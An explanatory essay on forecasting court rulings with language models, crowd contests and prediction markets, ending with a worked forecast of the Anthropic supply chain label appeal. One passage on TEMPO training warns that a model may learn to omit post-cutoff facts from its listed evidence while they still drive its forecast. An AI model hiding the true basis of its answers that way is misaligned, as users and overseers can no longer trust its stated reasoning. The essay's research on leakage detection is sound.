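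A forecaster can easily score well on votes without reading any briefs. Someone who predicted a 6–3 conservative win in every case would get all nine votes right whenever the Court divided along those lines, and six of nine whenever it unanimously reached the conservative result.

The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Supreme Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. In Stiglitz's data for the 2024 term, 43% of cases were unanimous and only 17% split 6–3.

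AI disputes are often both politically prominent and possible to decide on technical grounds without answering the main question. In Minnesota, xAI's delay in suing gave the judge such a ground. A forecaster who uses a language model should therefore ask separately how likely the court is to avoid the main question.

The four models Stillwell and Harrington tested date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Newer models may be better at spotting technical grounds, but they could still have the same bias, because language models learn a great deal from news coverage and commentary, which concentrate on the cases that divide the Court.

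Single predictions are harder to learn from. The National Law Review article on prediction tools reports forecasts by three legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, which were given the case materials after the argument in *Chatrie*, the geofence case. All three predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Okello Chatrie, two of them by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court later ruled 6–3, so the products came closer than the press reports, though none predicted the exact vote. The predictions were published before the ruling, so they were real forecasts.

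### Judgments as inputs

Many studies of legal prediction test models on old cases, and information from after the ruling can enter these tests in several ways. The most direct way is through the description of the case. Researchers rarely have the original filings, so they often take the facts from the published judgment. The judge wrote that account after deciding who won and may have chosen and worded the facts to support the result.

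Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the problem using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal and discrimination. Language models used each judgment to write a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. From these, a model had to predict a win, a loss or some other outcome. The summaries were supposed to leave out the outcome, but human reviewers found language that revealed it in about a quarter of the test claims.

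Watson and colleagues scored the models by macro-F1, which suits tasks where some outcomes are rarer than others. For each outcome,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall is the share of its actual instances that the model found. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across outcomes, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

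The researchers then looked at the 5,000 three-word phrases that one of their best models relied on. A language model flagged 200 of them, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the result. The table shows what happened when the researchers kept only those 200 phrases or removed them.

| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.1 |
| Trained on all phrases, giveaways removed from the test claims | 60.9 |
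| Trained and tested without the giveaways | 61.6 |
| Employment law PhD students with the same summaries | About 51 |

A model given only the wording that gives away the ruling beat the human experts, so a high score on this kind of text doesn't prove that a model can forecast. But removing that wording before training lowered a model's score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use published judgments if they check them for leaks.

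That conclusion depends on the list of 200 phrases, which is rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, the language model that drew up the list agreed with a law professor only 53% of the time about which ones revealed the result. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the name of a common type of claim and would be known from the day the worker filed it. The score of 56.1 overstates the effect of leaks if the list includes such harmless phrases, while the small drop after removing the listed phrases understates it if the list also misses phrases that reveal the result.

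A more direct check is to use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and co-authors, in which models performed worse with such documents than with judgment summaries. This may be partly because the earlier documents contain less of the relevant information.

### Recall and search

A language model may recall an outcome it appears to predict, because its training data may include the ruling itself or news reports about it. Testing on recent cases helps only if the rulings came after the training data end. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests GPT 5.4 on 30 cases that the European Court of Human Rights published from April 2025 onwards. The model could still recall some of those outcomes if its training data extend past the dates the cases were published.

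Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tried to measure how much later information influences a forecast. They break the model's written explanation into individual claims and look up when each became public. They then estimate each claim's influence with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages how much the forecast changes when the claim joins different combinations of the others. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from claims dated after the cutoff:

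leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| × ℓᵢ ÷ Σ |φᵢ|,

where φᵢ is the influence of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is too recent and 0 if it is not.

One of their tests used 100 recent Supreme Court cases with a cutoff between argument and decision. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, had to give the probability that the petitioner would win. (The Brier scores here are converted from their accuracy measure, which is 1 minus the Brier score.)

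| Instructions and tools | Leakage rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use only information from before the cutoff | 11.7% | 0.185 |
| Web search limited to pages dated before the cutoff | 32.5% | 0.165 |
| The same search, with a check on the date of every claim | 5.9% | 0.182 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaks add little to legal predictions, because precedent and other older material are enough. By contrast, performance in ranking stocks during the first months of the pandemic fell sharply once they suppressed the leaks.

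The legal figures are less reassuring when compared with a base rate. If petitioners won 70% of these cases, a forecaster who said 70% every time would score 0.21. The model beat that score by 0.025 without search and by 0.045 with it, so search nearly doubled its apparent skill. When the researchers removed claims with late dates, almost all of the extra improvement disappeared. Still, a model that regularly found the actual rulings would have scored close to zero, so most of the leaked material was probably commentary or other indirect evidence.

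The method also detects leakage only in the text a model writes. If a model's forecast was based on training data showing that the petitioner won, but its written explanation cited only old precedents, its measured leakage rate would be zero.

Search engines' date filters are a weak safeguard against leaks. Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on 827 general forecasting questions that were resolved after the models were trained, so any real leak had to come from the search. The leakage rate was still between 17% and 19%. Websites often update a page without changing its date, and the dates that search engines rely on can be wrong.

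Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, tried to train the habit of ignoring later information into the model. Their method has the model write several answers to each question, each with a dated list of evidence. If any answer in the group contains late evidence, the reward for each answer is

exp(−0.5 × number of late claims),

so an answer with none earns 1 and an answer with one earns about 0.61. Only when the whole group is clean does the reward depend on the quality of the forecast. Across legal, salary and stock predictions, this cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. But the reward depends on the evidence the model lists, so training may partly teach it to leave late facts off the list while they continue to influence the forecast.

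The safest test uses a model that was finished before the ruling and has no web access. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the 2024 term began, so Stiglitz's predictor could not have learned that term's rulings in its original training. A small risk of leakage remains because other language models extracted the features from the briefs. If their training data included the rulings, the outcomes may have influenced their descriptions of the stakes. But the predictor missed the *TikTok* ruling, one of the best-known of the term, which suggests that any such effect was weak.

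The four models in Stillwell and Harrington's test also came out before the term they predicted. Haim's results need more care because the 2023 term ended in mid-2024, so the training data of any later model could include the rulings. Live contests avoid this problem. In Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, the public competed against language models that *The Economist* had asked about cases still before the Court.

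### Lower courts and new AI questions

A model trained on the Supreme Court would be badly wrong in the courts of appeals without retraining. It predicts reversal when it has little information about a case, but those courts reverse only about 13% of the private civil appeals that end in a clear affirmance or reversal. Accuracy is also useless as a measure there, because always predicting affirmance would be right 87% of the time. Even the Brier score has less room to improve, since forecasting a 13% chance of reversal in every case already scores 0.11.

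Stiglitz regards the federal circuits as the natural next step, because they decide far more cases and precedent binds them more tightly. *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* describes a digitized collection of 380,000 circuit court cases and a million judges' votes going back to 1891.

Circuit judges' votes are less informative about each judge than the Supreme Court justices' votes are. About 97% of circuit decisions are unanimous, and most are short and unsigned. Stiglitz notes that unsigned opinions give a model less to learn from. A model that depends on the judges' identities also can't make a prediction until the court names the panel, which some circuits don't do until the day of the argument.

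The shortage is worse for new legal questions. By mid-2025, two judges of the same court had issued early rulings on whether AI training is fair use, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and they disagreed about the reasoning. No model can learn a reliable pattern from two cases. Stiglitz expects unstable performance even on subjects such as Indian law, where the Supreme Court hears cases only occasionally.

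Language models have an advantage over the older methods because they can compare a new dispute with similar earlier ones. The random forest could only put a case about AI training into an existing category. But the parties often disagree about which comparison is right. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit had to consider whether an AI agent that shops for a user "accesses" Amazon's servers under a computer hacking law. A model that compares the agent to an intruder will predict a different winner from one that compares it to the customer's own browser.

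A forecaster can at least test how well a model predicts ordinary appeals in the same court. The Ninth Circuit reversed in about 140 private civil appeals in the year to September 2025, enough for a useful test if the model's training data end before the rulings. A random sample of 100 appeals would include only about 13 reversals, which is too few.

Suppose such a test showed that the model predicted reversal in 30% of the appeals that ended in reversal and 10% of those that ended in affirmance (both figures are invented). Its prediction of reversal would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise a 13% chance of reversal to about 31%. For an appeal on a new AI question, with few similar past cases, a ratio of 2 would be more prudent and would give a forecast of 23%.

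## Human crowds and prediction markets

Forecasters can also pool many people's judgments by running a prediction contest or consulting a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose prices serve as forecasts. Contest players have predicted Supreme Court rulings about as well as the best statistical models. Markets on court cases have a much shorter record, and some of those on AI disputes attract little money or use unexpected definitions of success.

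### FantasySCOTUS

The best-known contest is FantasySCOTUS, a free online league that Josh Blackman started in 2009. Players predict how each justice will vote and earn ten points for every correct prediction. In the league's first term, the crowd got more than half of the 81 cases right, which is unimpressive because the Court usually reverses the lower court's decision. The top-ranked players got 75% right.

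*FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (2011), on Josh Blackman's blog, compared the crowd's predictions with those of the Supreme Court lawyer Tom Goldstein for the last 14 cases of a term. The crowd got 11 right and Goldstein got 9. Goldstein made no prediction in two of the cases, so he was right in 9 out of 12, or 75%, close to the crowd's 79%.

In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) tested different ways of combining predictions from more than 7,000 players for 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms.

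| Method | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always predicting reversal | 64.6% |
| Majority of all players | 66.4% |
| Most accurate player to date | 65.7% |
| Most accurate player with at least five earlier cases | 72.8% |
| The 22 most accurate players with at least five earlier cases, weighted by rank | 80.8% |

A simple majority vote was barely more accurate than always predicting reversal. Following the most accurate player helped only when that player had some experience, because a player who has predicted only one case and got it right has a perfect record. The best method gave the top-ranked player about eight times the weight of the 22nd.

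The 80.8% figure is too optimistic as a guide to new cases. Each method used only information from before the ruling, but Katz and colleagues identified the best of 277,201 methods after seeing all the results. The average method got about 74% right, still well above the baseline. Most of these methods depend on players staying long enough to build a record, but few did. The median player took part in one term, and only six players took part in all six terms.

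Stiglitz compared the model with FantasySCOTUS, a human crowd that predicted about 80% of votes and 76% of cases correctly in the October 2024 term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025) reports that the crowd got 83% of cases right the term before. The 76% is 42 of 55 cases, only about two more than always predicting reversal would have got right.

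Players can change their predictions "at any time up to decision release", according to the FantasySCOTUS website. They can therefore use press commentary, the Court's other rulings and the time the decision is taking, none of which the model had. The crowd may have predicted votes better than the model partly because of this extra information, and a crowd forecast made on the day of argument would probably be less accurate.

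Muzyka, the winner that term, was a political science student with no legal training. Muzyka scored 4,840 points out of 4,950, which implies 484 correct votes out of 495. This is not a realistic target for other forecasters, because it was the best result in a large field and late updates may have improved it. Muzyka relied mainly on oral argument and listened for friendly questions, on the theory that justices rarely help a side they will vote against. Dickinson's word counts suggested instead that criticism is the better guide, but a person can use context that word counts miss.

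Muzyka also found technical cases about the wording of statutes harder to predict than prominent constitutional ones. If other players have the same difficulty, a crowd would be less reliable at predicting whether a court will find that an AI agent "accesses" a server than whether it will find that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment.

Good Judgment Open worked with *The Economist* to run the SCOTUSbot challenge, a contest between the public and language models. The challenge closed on July 1, 2026, but the organizers do not appear to have published results.

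### From a price to a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 40 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance can expect to gain 10 cents by buying it, and someone who thinks the chance is 30% can expect to gain 10 cents by selling it. The price settles where buyers and sellers balance, so a price of 40 cents is roughly a 40% forecast that gives more weight to the views of people who risk more money.

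The two largest exchanges are Kalshi, which a federal agency regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. They handle billions of dollars in trades each month (Asterisk, 2026). Little of that money concerns courts. *Kalshi's fight over sports betting is hurtling towards the Supreme Court* (Roberts, 2026) cites reports that sports accounted for over 85% of bets on Kalshi. Kalshi's legal position is unsettled because appeals courts have issued conflicting rulings on its markets (ReadWrite, *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face Appeals Court Split*, 2026). If some states could shut their residents out, fewer people would be left to correct a wrong price.

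**Fees** cause only small errors. Kalshi's fee in dollars per contract is

0.07 × price × (1 − price),

which is about 1.3 cents on a 25-cent contract. A trader who thinks the true chance is 26% would lose money by buying at 25 cents, so an error of a point or so can persist.

**Thin trading** can cause larger errors in market prices. When few people trade, a single order can move the price, and the latest price may be older than the latest news. Election markets have a good record where trading is heavy. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found Kalshi more accurate than every poll-based model in the national presidential race and in state and Senate races. The exception was markets on individual House districts, which Kalshi ran for only six days.

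Prices can also be systematically wrong. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on the two exchanges and found that political prices tend to be too close to 50%. A simple version of Le's correction is

adjusted probability = pᵇ ÷ (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ),

where p is the price and b measures the distortion. If b is 1, the price needs no correction. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts about a week before the outcome, b was about 1.83, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%. (The full correction has a second term for any general bias towards "yes" or "no".)

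Large traders may make this worse. On Kalshi, b was 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This is surprising because economists usually expect large trades to carry better information. The pattern was not reliable on Polymarket, which suggests that it depends on something specific to Kalshi.

Le has no separate category for court rulings, and nobody appears to have published a study of calibration across many legal markets. Calibration also varies within the political category. For contracts about the Trump administration, b ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left, so some prices were too extreme. A forecaster should not apply the 1.83 figure to a court case, but should allow for more uncertainty than the price suggests.

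### The market on the tariff ruling

The largest early test of a prediction market on a court ruling was *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court case on the tariffs that the Federal Circuit had ruled unlawful. Kalshi and Polymarket opened contracts on September 2, 2025, on whether the Court would rule in favor of the tariffs.

| Time | Event | Price of a government win |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | Both sides file their main briefs | Mostly 40–50 cents on Polymarket, at times in the 30s on Kalshi |
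| November 5, morning | Before oral argument | About 40 cents |
| November 5, during argument | The government's lawyer answers questions | As low as 18 cents |
| After argument | Trading settles | About 25 cents |
| January 2026 | No ruling yet | Up to the mid-30s, then lower |
| February 20, 2026 | The Court rules against the tariffs | Contract pays nothing |

Even before the argument, traders gave the government a much lower chance of winning than the roughly 70% that is usual for a party asking the Court to reverse. They had good reason to depart from that base rate, because the justices would probably have taken a case this important whether or not they thought the Federal Circuit was wrong.

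The briefs barely moved the price, probably because both sides had already made their main arguments in the lower courts. The hearing moved it a lot, and the price had reached 18 cents before the challengers' lawyer began to speak. A fall from 40% to 25% halves the odds, from 0.67 to 0.33, so traders in effect gave the hearing a likelihood ratio of 2 against the government. In the large Supreme Court sample, harder questioning of the party seeking reversal had a ratio of only about 1.4. The traders could also hear what the justices asked, but the price does not show which questions persuaded them.

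Most of the money was bet after the hearing. Fox Business' *Prediction markets put Trump tariff win at 24%* reported trading of just over $1 million on each exchange the following week, and the total later passed $10 million. The prices from September and October, when a business might have most wanted a forecast, therefore came from a much smaller market.

The Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency powers law does not authorize tariffs (Bomboy, 2026). The market had favored the correct outcome, while the Federal Circuit's earlier stay had seemed to favor the government. The hearing improved the forecast in this case, from a Brier score of 0.16 for the price on the morning of the argument to 0.06 for a price of 25 cents.

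The ruling does not show that 25% was the right probability, because the government would probably also have lost if its true chance had been 5% or 45%. With the range of b that Le found for contracts about the Trump administration, a 25-cent price could correspond to a probability anywhere from about 14% to 36%.

A researcher would need about 75 contracts priced at 25 cents, all on unrelated cases, to tell whether such contracts pay out 25% of the time or only 15%. The Supreme Court decides fewer argued cases than that in a term, and only some of them would have contracts priced near 25 cents.

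### Defining a win

The tariff contracts combined two legal questions. President Trump had imposed "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries and separate "trafficking" tariffs over drug smuggling, under different orders and for different reasons. The Court could have upheld one set and struck down the other.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong track records, asked about each set of tariffs separately. Adler, who leads the company's question team, explains why in *One Question, Two Tariffs*. Polymarket's contract depended on whether the Court reversed or vacated the Federal Circuit's ruling that the tariffs went beyond the law. If the decision had been split, Polymarket would have had to decide whether the government had won, while Good Judgment would have resolved one question "yes" and the other "no".

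Its forecasters at first gave the reciprocal tariffs a higher chance of being struck down than the other set. The two forecasts converged after oral argument, and the Court treated both sets alike. By early February the forecasters gave the government about a 20% chance of winning on the reciprocal tariffs, while Polymarket's price implied about 25%. Adler rightly treats this gap as minor, since it amounts to a difference of only about 0.02 in Brier score.

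Pricing a combined contract requires an estimate of how closely the two decisions are linked, as well as a forecast for each. Suppose the Court has a 75% chance of striking down the reciprocal tariffs and a 65% chance of striking down the trafficking tariffs (invented figures). Depending on the link, the chance that it strikes down both could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, and the chance of a split decision anywhere from 10% to 60%.

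A forecaster has to define a "win" before estimating its probability. In *xAI v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit could vacate the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction and tell the judge to reconsider. Reporters might call that a win for xAI, but California's law would remain in force. A usable question specifies the court, the claim and the deadline. It also specifies how to score a partial win, an order that sends the case back, and a settlement that prevents any ruling.

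### Markets on AI cases

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission, has the fullest price record of any AI case. In January 2026, prediction markets put Musk's chance of winning at 67%, according to Capital Brief's *Is Elon Musk winning his court fight over OpenAI?*. Semafor reported that the price on Kalshi fell from 58 cents when the trial began to nearly 20 cents after closing arguments. In May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

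The January price had a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The price after closing arguments scored 0.04, but by then the verdict was only days away. The newsletter Briefs put total trading on the Kalshi contract at $890,000 during the trial and cited Eric Zitzewitz, an economist, on why traders are drawn to markets that are about to settle. As in the tariff case, traders had bet the least money when a forecast would have been most useful.

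A separate Polymarket contract let traders bet on whether Musk would win a settlement of at least $10 billion before 2027. On May 8 it implied a 16% chance, according to Improve the News. Kalshi's price for a Musk win had been between 36 and 40 cents after his testimony. Both numbers could have been right, because Musk could win in court without getting a settlement that large.

In late April, Kalshi traders gave The New York Times a 70.5% chance of winning its copyright suit against OpenAI, part of the litigation before Judge Stein. The meaning of that price depends on how the contract treats settlements. If a settlement counted as a "no", the price would leave at most 29.5% for a settlement and an OpenAI victory combined, which seems too low given that around two-thirds of disputes in American litigation settle. If a settlement counted as a win, the price would be more plausible but would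 be weak evidence of how a court will rule on fair use.

The contracts on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon differ even more from a forecast of the ruling. On Polymarket, traders bet on whether the supply chain risk label would be removed by a set date. According to the contract terms on the trading site Accrue, a final court ruling against the label or a government reversal would count, but a temporary block would not. Only $14,000 had been traded by July 2026, with $1 in the previous day, so the contract's price was nearly worthless as a signal.

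Another market, on whether Anthropic would make a deal with the Pentagon, had drawn about ten times as much money ($137,000). But Accrue shows that a court victory would count only if it came with a contract, so traders were betting on a negotiation rather than on the ruling.

Early in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* cited prediction markets that put the label's chance of surviving at 28%. The D.C. Circuit panel upheld it in September, though Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Early prices have thus favored the wrong outcome in the Musk case and, so far, in the Anthropic case. If those prices were accurate probabilities and the cases were unrelated, two such misses would happen about 9% of the time. This is a reason for caution about early prices on AI disputes, but two cases are too few to show that the prices are biased.

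## Combining the signals, tested on two AI appeals

A forecaster who has assessed the stay, the panel and the oral argument separately still has to combine them into a single probability. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives an overconfident result when the same judges produced several of the signals. This section tests the combined estimate on two AI appeals that ended four days apart in September 2026, one about military procurement and the other about copyright.

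### Adding signals in log-odds

Forecasters often work with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying ratios then becomes addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(ratio 1) + log(ratio 2) + …

In natural logarithms, a ratio of 3 adds 1.10, a ratio of 2 adds 0.69, and a ratio of ½ subtracts 0.69, so two equally strong signals for opposite sides cancel out.

Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds, where the log-odds are zero, and sees three signals with illustrative likelihood ratios of 2, 2 and 3. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.48, which corresponds to odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. This calculation is correct only if the signals are independent given the outcome.

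Signals from a single panel are rarely independent. A judge who has long deferred to the military will tend to refuse a stay against the Pentagon, question the Pentagon's opponent sharply and then vote for the Pentagon.

The next table shows the size of the error in an invented set of 200 appeals.

| Signals in the government's favor | Government wins (100 appeals) | Government loses (100 appeals) |
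|---|---|---|
| Friendly panel and hostile questions to its opponent | 50 | 20 |
| Friendly panel only | 10 | 10 |
| Hostile questions only | 10 | 10 |
| Neither | 30 | 60 |

A friendly panel appears in 60 of the wins and 30 of the losses, so its ratio is 2. The same is true of hostile questions. The two signals appear together in 50 wins and 20 losses, so their combined ratio is 2.5, which raises even odds to 71%. Multiplying their separate ratios would give 4 and a forecast of 80%. That is too high because hostile questions had a ratio of only 1.25 among the appeals with a friendly panel.

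The exact solution is to measure each new signal only among cases that already have the earlier ones. Nobody has done that for AI appeals, so a forecaster has to choose a discount by judgment, for example by multiplying the sum of the ratios' logarithms by a weight between 0 and 1. With a weight of one half, ratios of 2, 2 and 3 add 1.24 to the log-odds instead of 2.48, which lowers the forecast from 92% to 78%.

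The choice of one half is arbitrary. The strongest of the three signals would give 75% by itself, so halving the total gives the other two almost no weight. With ratios of 3 and 1.2, halving gives a combined ratio of 1.9, which is lower than the stronger signal's ratio alone. Counting the strongest signal in full and halving only the rest avoids this problem, and gives 86% in the original example. A forecaster who has no idea how much the signals overlap should give a range from 75% to 92%.

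The discount should apply only to signals that share a cause, never to the base rate. A market price after oral argument belongs in the same group as the judges' questions because the traders had heard those questions.

### Two cases over one label

The Anthropic dispute began as a contract negotiation. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic and, within days, formally labeled it a supply chain risk.

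*Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) explains why Hegseth's use of two laws led to two cases. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers military supply chains, and Anthropic challenged its use in a San Francisco district court. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers purchasing across the federal government, and Congress sends challenges to its use directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

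On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 label. She found Anthropic likely to win on three separate grounds: retaliation for speech, denial of due process and violations of administrative law. Her ruling looked like strong evidence about the D.C. case because she had examined the same dispute on a similar record and reached a view on the merits.

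Lin's decision was weak evidence of how the D.C. Circuit would rule, because that court was not reviewing it and had no duty to follow it. Anthropic (2026) itself told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that § 4713 was "a different statutory authority". The difference in wording hurt the company. Lin had rejected the idea that a vendor becomes an "adversary" under § 3252 by pushing back, but § 4713 covers what "any person" might do. Section 4713 also lets an agency act first and give notice later if national security is urgent, which gave the government an answer to the due process claim.

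The government also had a narrower action to defend in the D.C. case, which concerned only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Hegseth's ban covered any dealings between Anthropic and defense contractors, even on civilian work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor, so a judge could agree with her about the wider ban and still uphold the narrower exclusion.

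The two cases did share a First Amendment claim, so the forecaster should have given the injunction a ratio slightly above 1, but counted Lin's views only once. Her final decision, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), came on August 27, four weeks before the D.C. ruling, and favored Anthropic on most claims. It was an important win, but after the injunction it gave the forecaster little new evidence about how other judges would rule.

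The parties' conduct in California was no more useful for forecasting. The government appealed the injunction without asking for an emergency stay, perhaps because the injunction still let the Pentagon switch to other vendors. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

### The stay order of April 8

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the § 4713 label during the case. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on April 8 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, mainly financial, but thought a stay would interfere too much with the military during an active conflict. They wrote that they "do not broach the merits at this time."

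Some people who commented publicly on the order ignored that sentence. According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" and described it as a stay in the government's favor, but the court had denied a stay that Anthropic wanted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* reproduced the order the same day, and even its author was still working out how it fit with the California injunction.

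A forecaster who applied the immigration study's ratios for unexplained refusals, 0.5 to 0.8, would have lowered Anthropic's odds too much, because these judges explained their refusal and their reasons concerned harm. They also wrote that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and called the legal questions "novel and difficult". They expedited the hearing, scheduling argument for May 19, less than six weeks away, which suggested that they took the petition seriously.

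The order still contained a hint in the government's favor. To show why a stay would burden the military, the judges described Claude's built-in safeguards, a disagreement over its use in military operations and the collapse of trust between the two sides. Those facts could also support the label itself, so it is reasonable to treat them as offsetting some of the encouragement in the phrase "substantial challenges".

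The most useful part of the order was its list of questions for the parties to answer:

1. Did the court have jurisdiction over the petition?
2. Had the government taken any specific purchasing action that the court could review?
3. Could Anthropic affect how its models worked, before or after delivery?

Two of these had nothing to do with whether the label was justified, so a forecast had to allow for the possibility of a dismissal, which would have left the label in place without a ruling on its legality.

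### The panel, the briefs and the argument

The panel changed early in the case. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a March 13 order that lists Judge Robert Wilkins, an Obama appointee, with Katsas and Rao. By April 8, Henderson had replaced Wilkins, so all three judges were Republican appointees. A National Review article described this panel as "as good as it gets for the administration", but also called the label absurd. By late April, it was public that the same three judges would also hear the argument.

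In Cohen's data, private parties won 18% of cases against the federal government before panels with no Democratic appointees. The average over random draws in the earlier example was 22%, so the ratio of the two rates is about 0.8. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted that Katsas and Rao had leaned heavily towards national security concerns in the past. This was more specific and better evidence than party, and a forecaster who used it should have given party little or no weight.

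The outside briefs, by contrast, favored Anthropic, with fifteen supporting it and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, retired senior officers and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. Applying Collins's Supreme Court estimate to a lead of 14 briefs would have raised a 15% chance of winning to 40%.

Individual remarks at the May 19 argument were informative, but the count of questions was again a poor guide. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson called the label "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice by the company.

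Other reports were more cautious. Whitford (2026) wrote that both sides faced scrutiny and that, apart from Henderson's remark, the questioning was fairly even. Notice & Comment wrote that Rao seemed sympathetic to the government but warned that questions may not predict votes. The evidence was therefore strong on Henderson and fairly good on Rao, while the reading of Katsas depended more on one report. Anthropic needed the vote of at least one of Rao and Katsas.

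Two days after the argument, the judges asked for extra briefs on their own initiative, which suggests that they had not settled every issue. On June 24 they asked for another round, and Henderson recorded that she would have refused it. Her objection was a mild sign that the panel was divided, but it did not show which side had the majority.

### From the signals to a forecast

The table shows how the estimated probability that Anthropic would win changes with each piece of this evidence. The estimate starts at the D.C. Circuit's reversal rate for agency orders. All the ratios are illustrative.

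| Date in 2026 | Evidence | Ratio for an Anthropic win | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Base rate only | | 15% |
| March 26 | California injunction | 1.2 | 18% |
| April 8 | Stay refused because of harm to the military | 1 | 18% |
| April 8 | "Substantial challenges" and an early hearing | 1.5 | 24% |
| April 8 | Three Republican appointees | 0.9 | 22% |
| April 22–23 | Outside briefs, 15 to 1 | 1 | 22% |
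| May 19 | Two of three judges skeptical of Anthropic | ⅓ | 9% |
| August 27 | California summary judgment | 1 | 9% |

The ratio for the panel is 0.9 instead of 0.8 because much of the same information came out later in the judges' questions. The ratio for the questions is stronger than the Supreme Court question counts would justify because two skeptical judges make a majority on this panel.

Estimating each vote separately is a useful check. Suppose that after the argument Henderson had a 90% chance of voting for Anthropic, and Katsas and Rao each had a 15% chance. If the three votes were independent, Anthropic would have a 25% chance of getting at least two. If Katsas and Rao were certain to vote together, its chance would be 15%. Treating linked votes as independent can therefore overstate the chances of the side that needs to win over one of several similar judges.

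Both methods are rough, and the gap between 9% and 25% fairly reflects the uncertainty. A forecaster who gave weight to both might have settled on about 15%, the same as the base rate before any signal arrived.

The starting point mattered more than most of the signals. Alan Rozenshtein and Michael Endrias had predicted at Lawfare that the label would not survive in court, and some prediction markets had put its chance of survival at only 28%. A forecaster who was impressed enough by such views to start at 50% would have ended at 35% with the ratios in the table. (Rozenshtein later filed one of the briefs supporting Anthropic.)

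### The ruling of September 25

The court upheld the label 2–1, with Katsas writing the opinion and Rao joining it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

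The reported remarks at argument matched all three votes. The appointing president's party was a less accurate guide. President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so anyone who expected the Republican appointees to vote together would have predicted a unanimous ruling. The stay order was a worse guide to her vote. No judge recorded a dissent from it, yet she later rejected the label completely. She could think that Hegseth had broken the law and still think that the military should not have to keep using Claude during the case.

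The oral argument was also useful for predicting the grounds of the ruling. The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The majority also cited the dispute over a military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas had raised almost the same concern at the argument in May.

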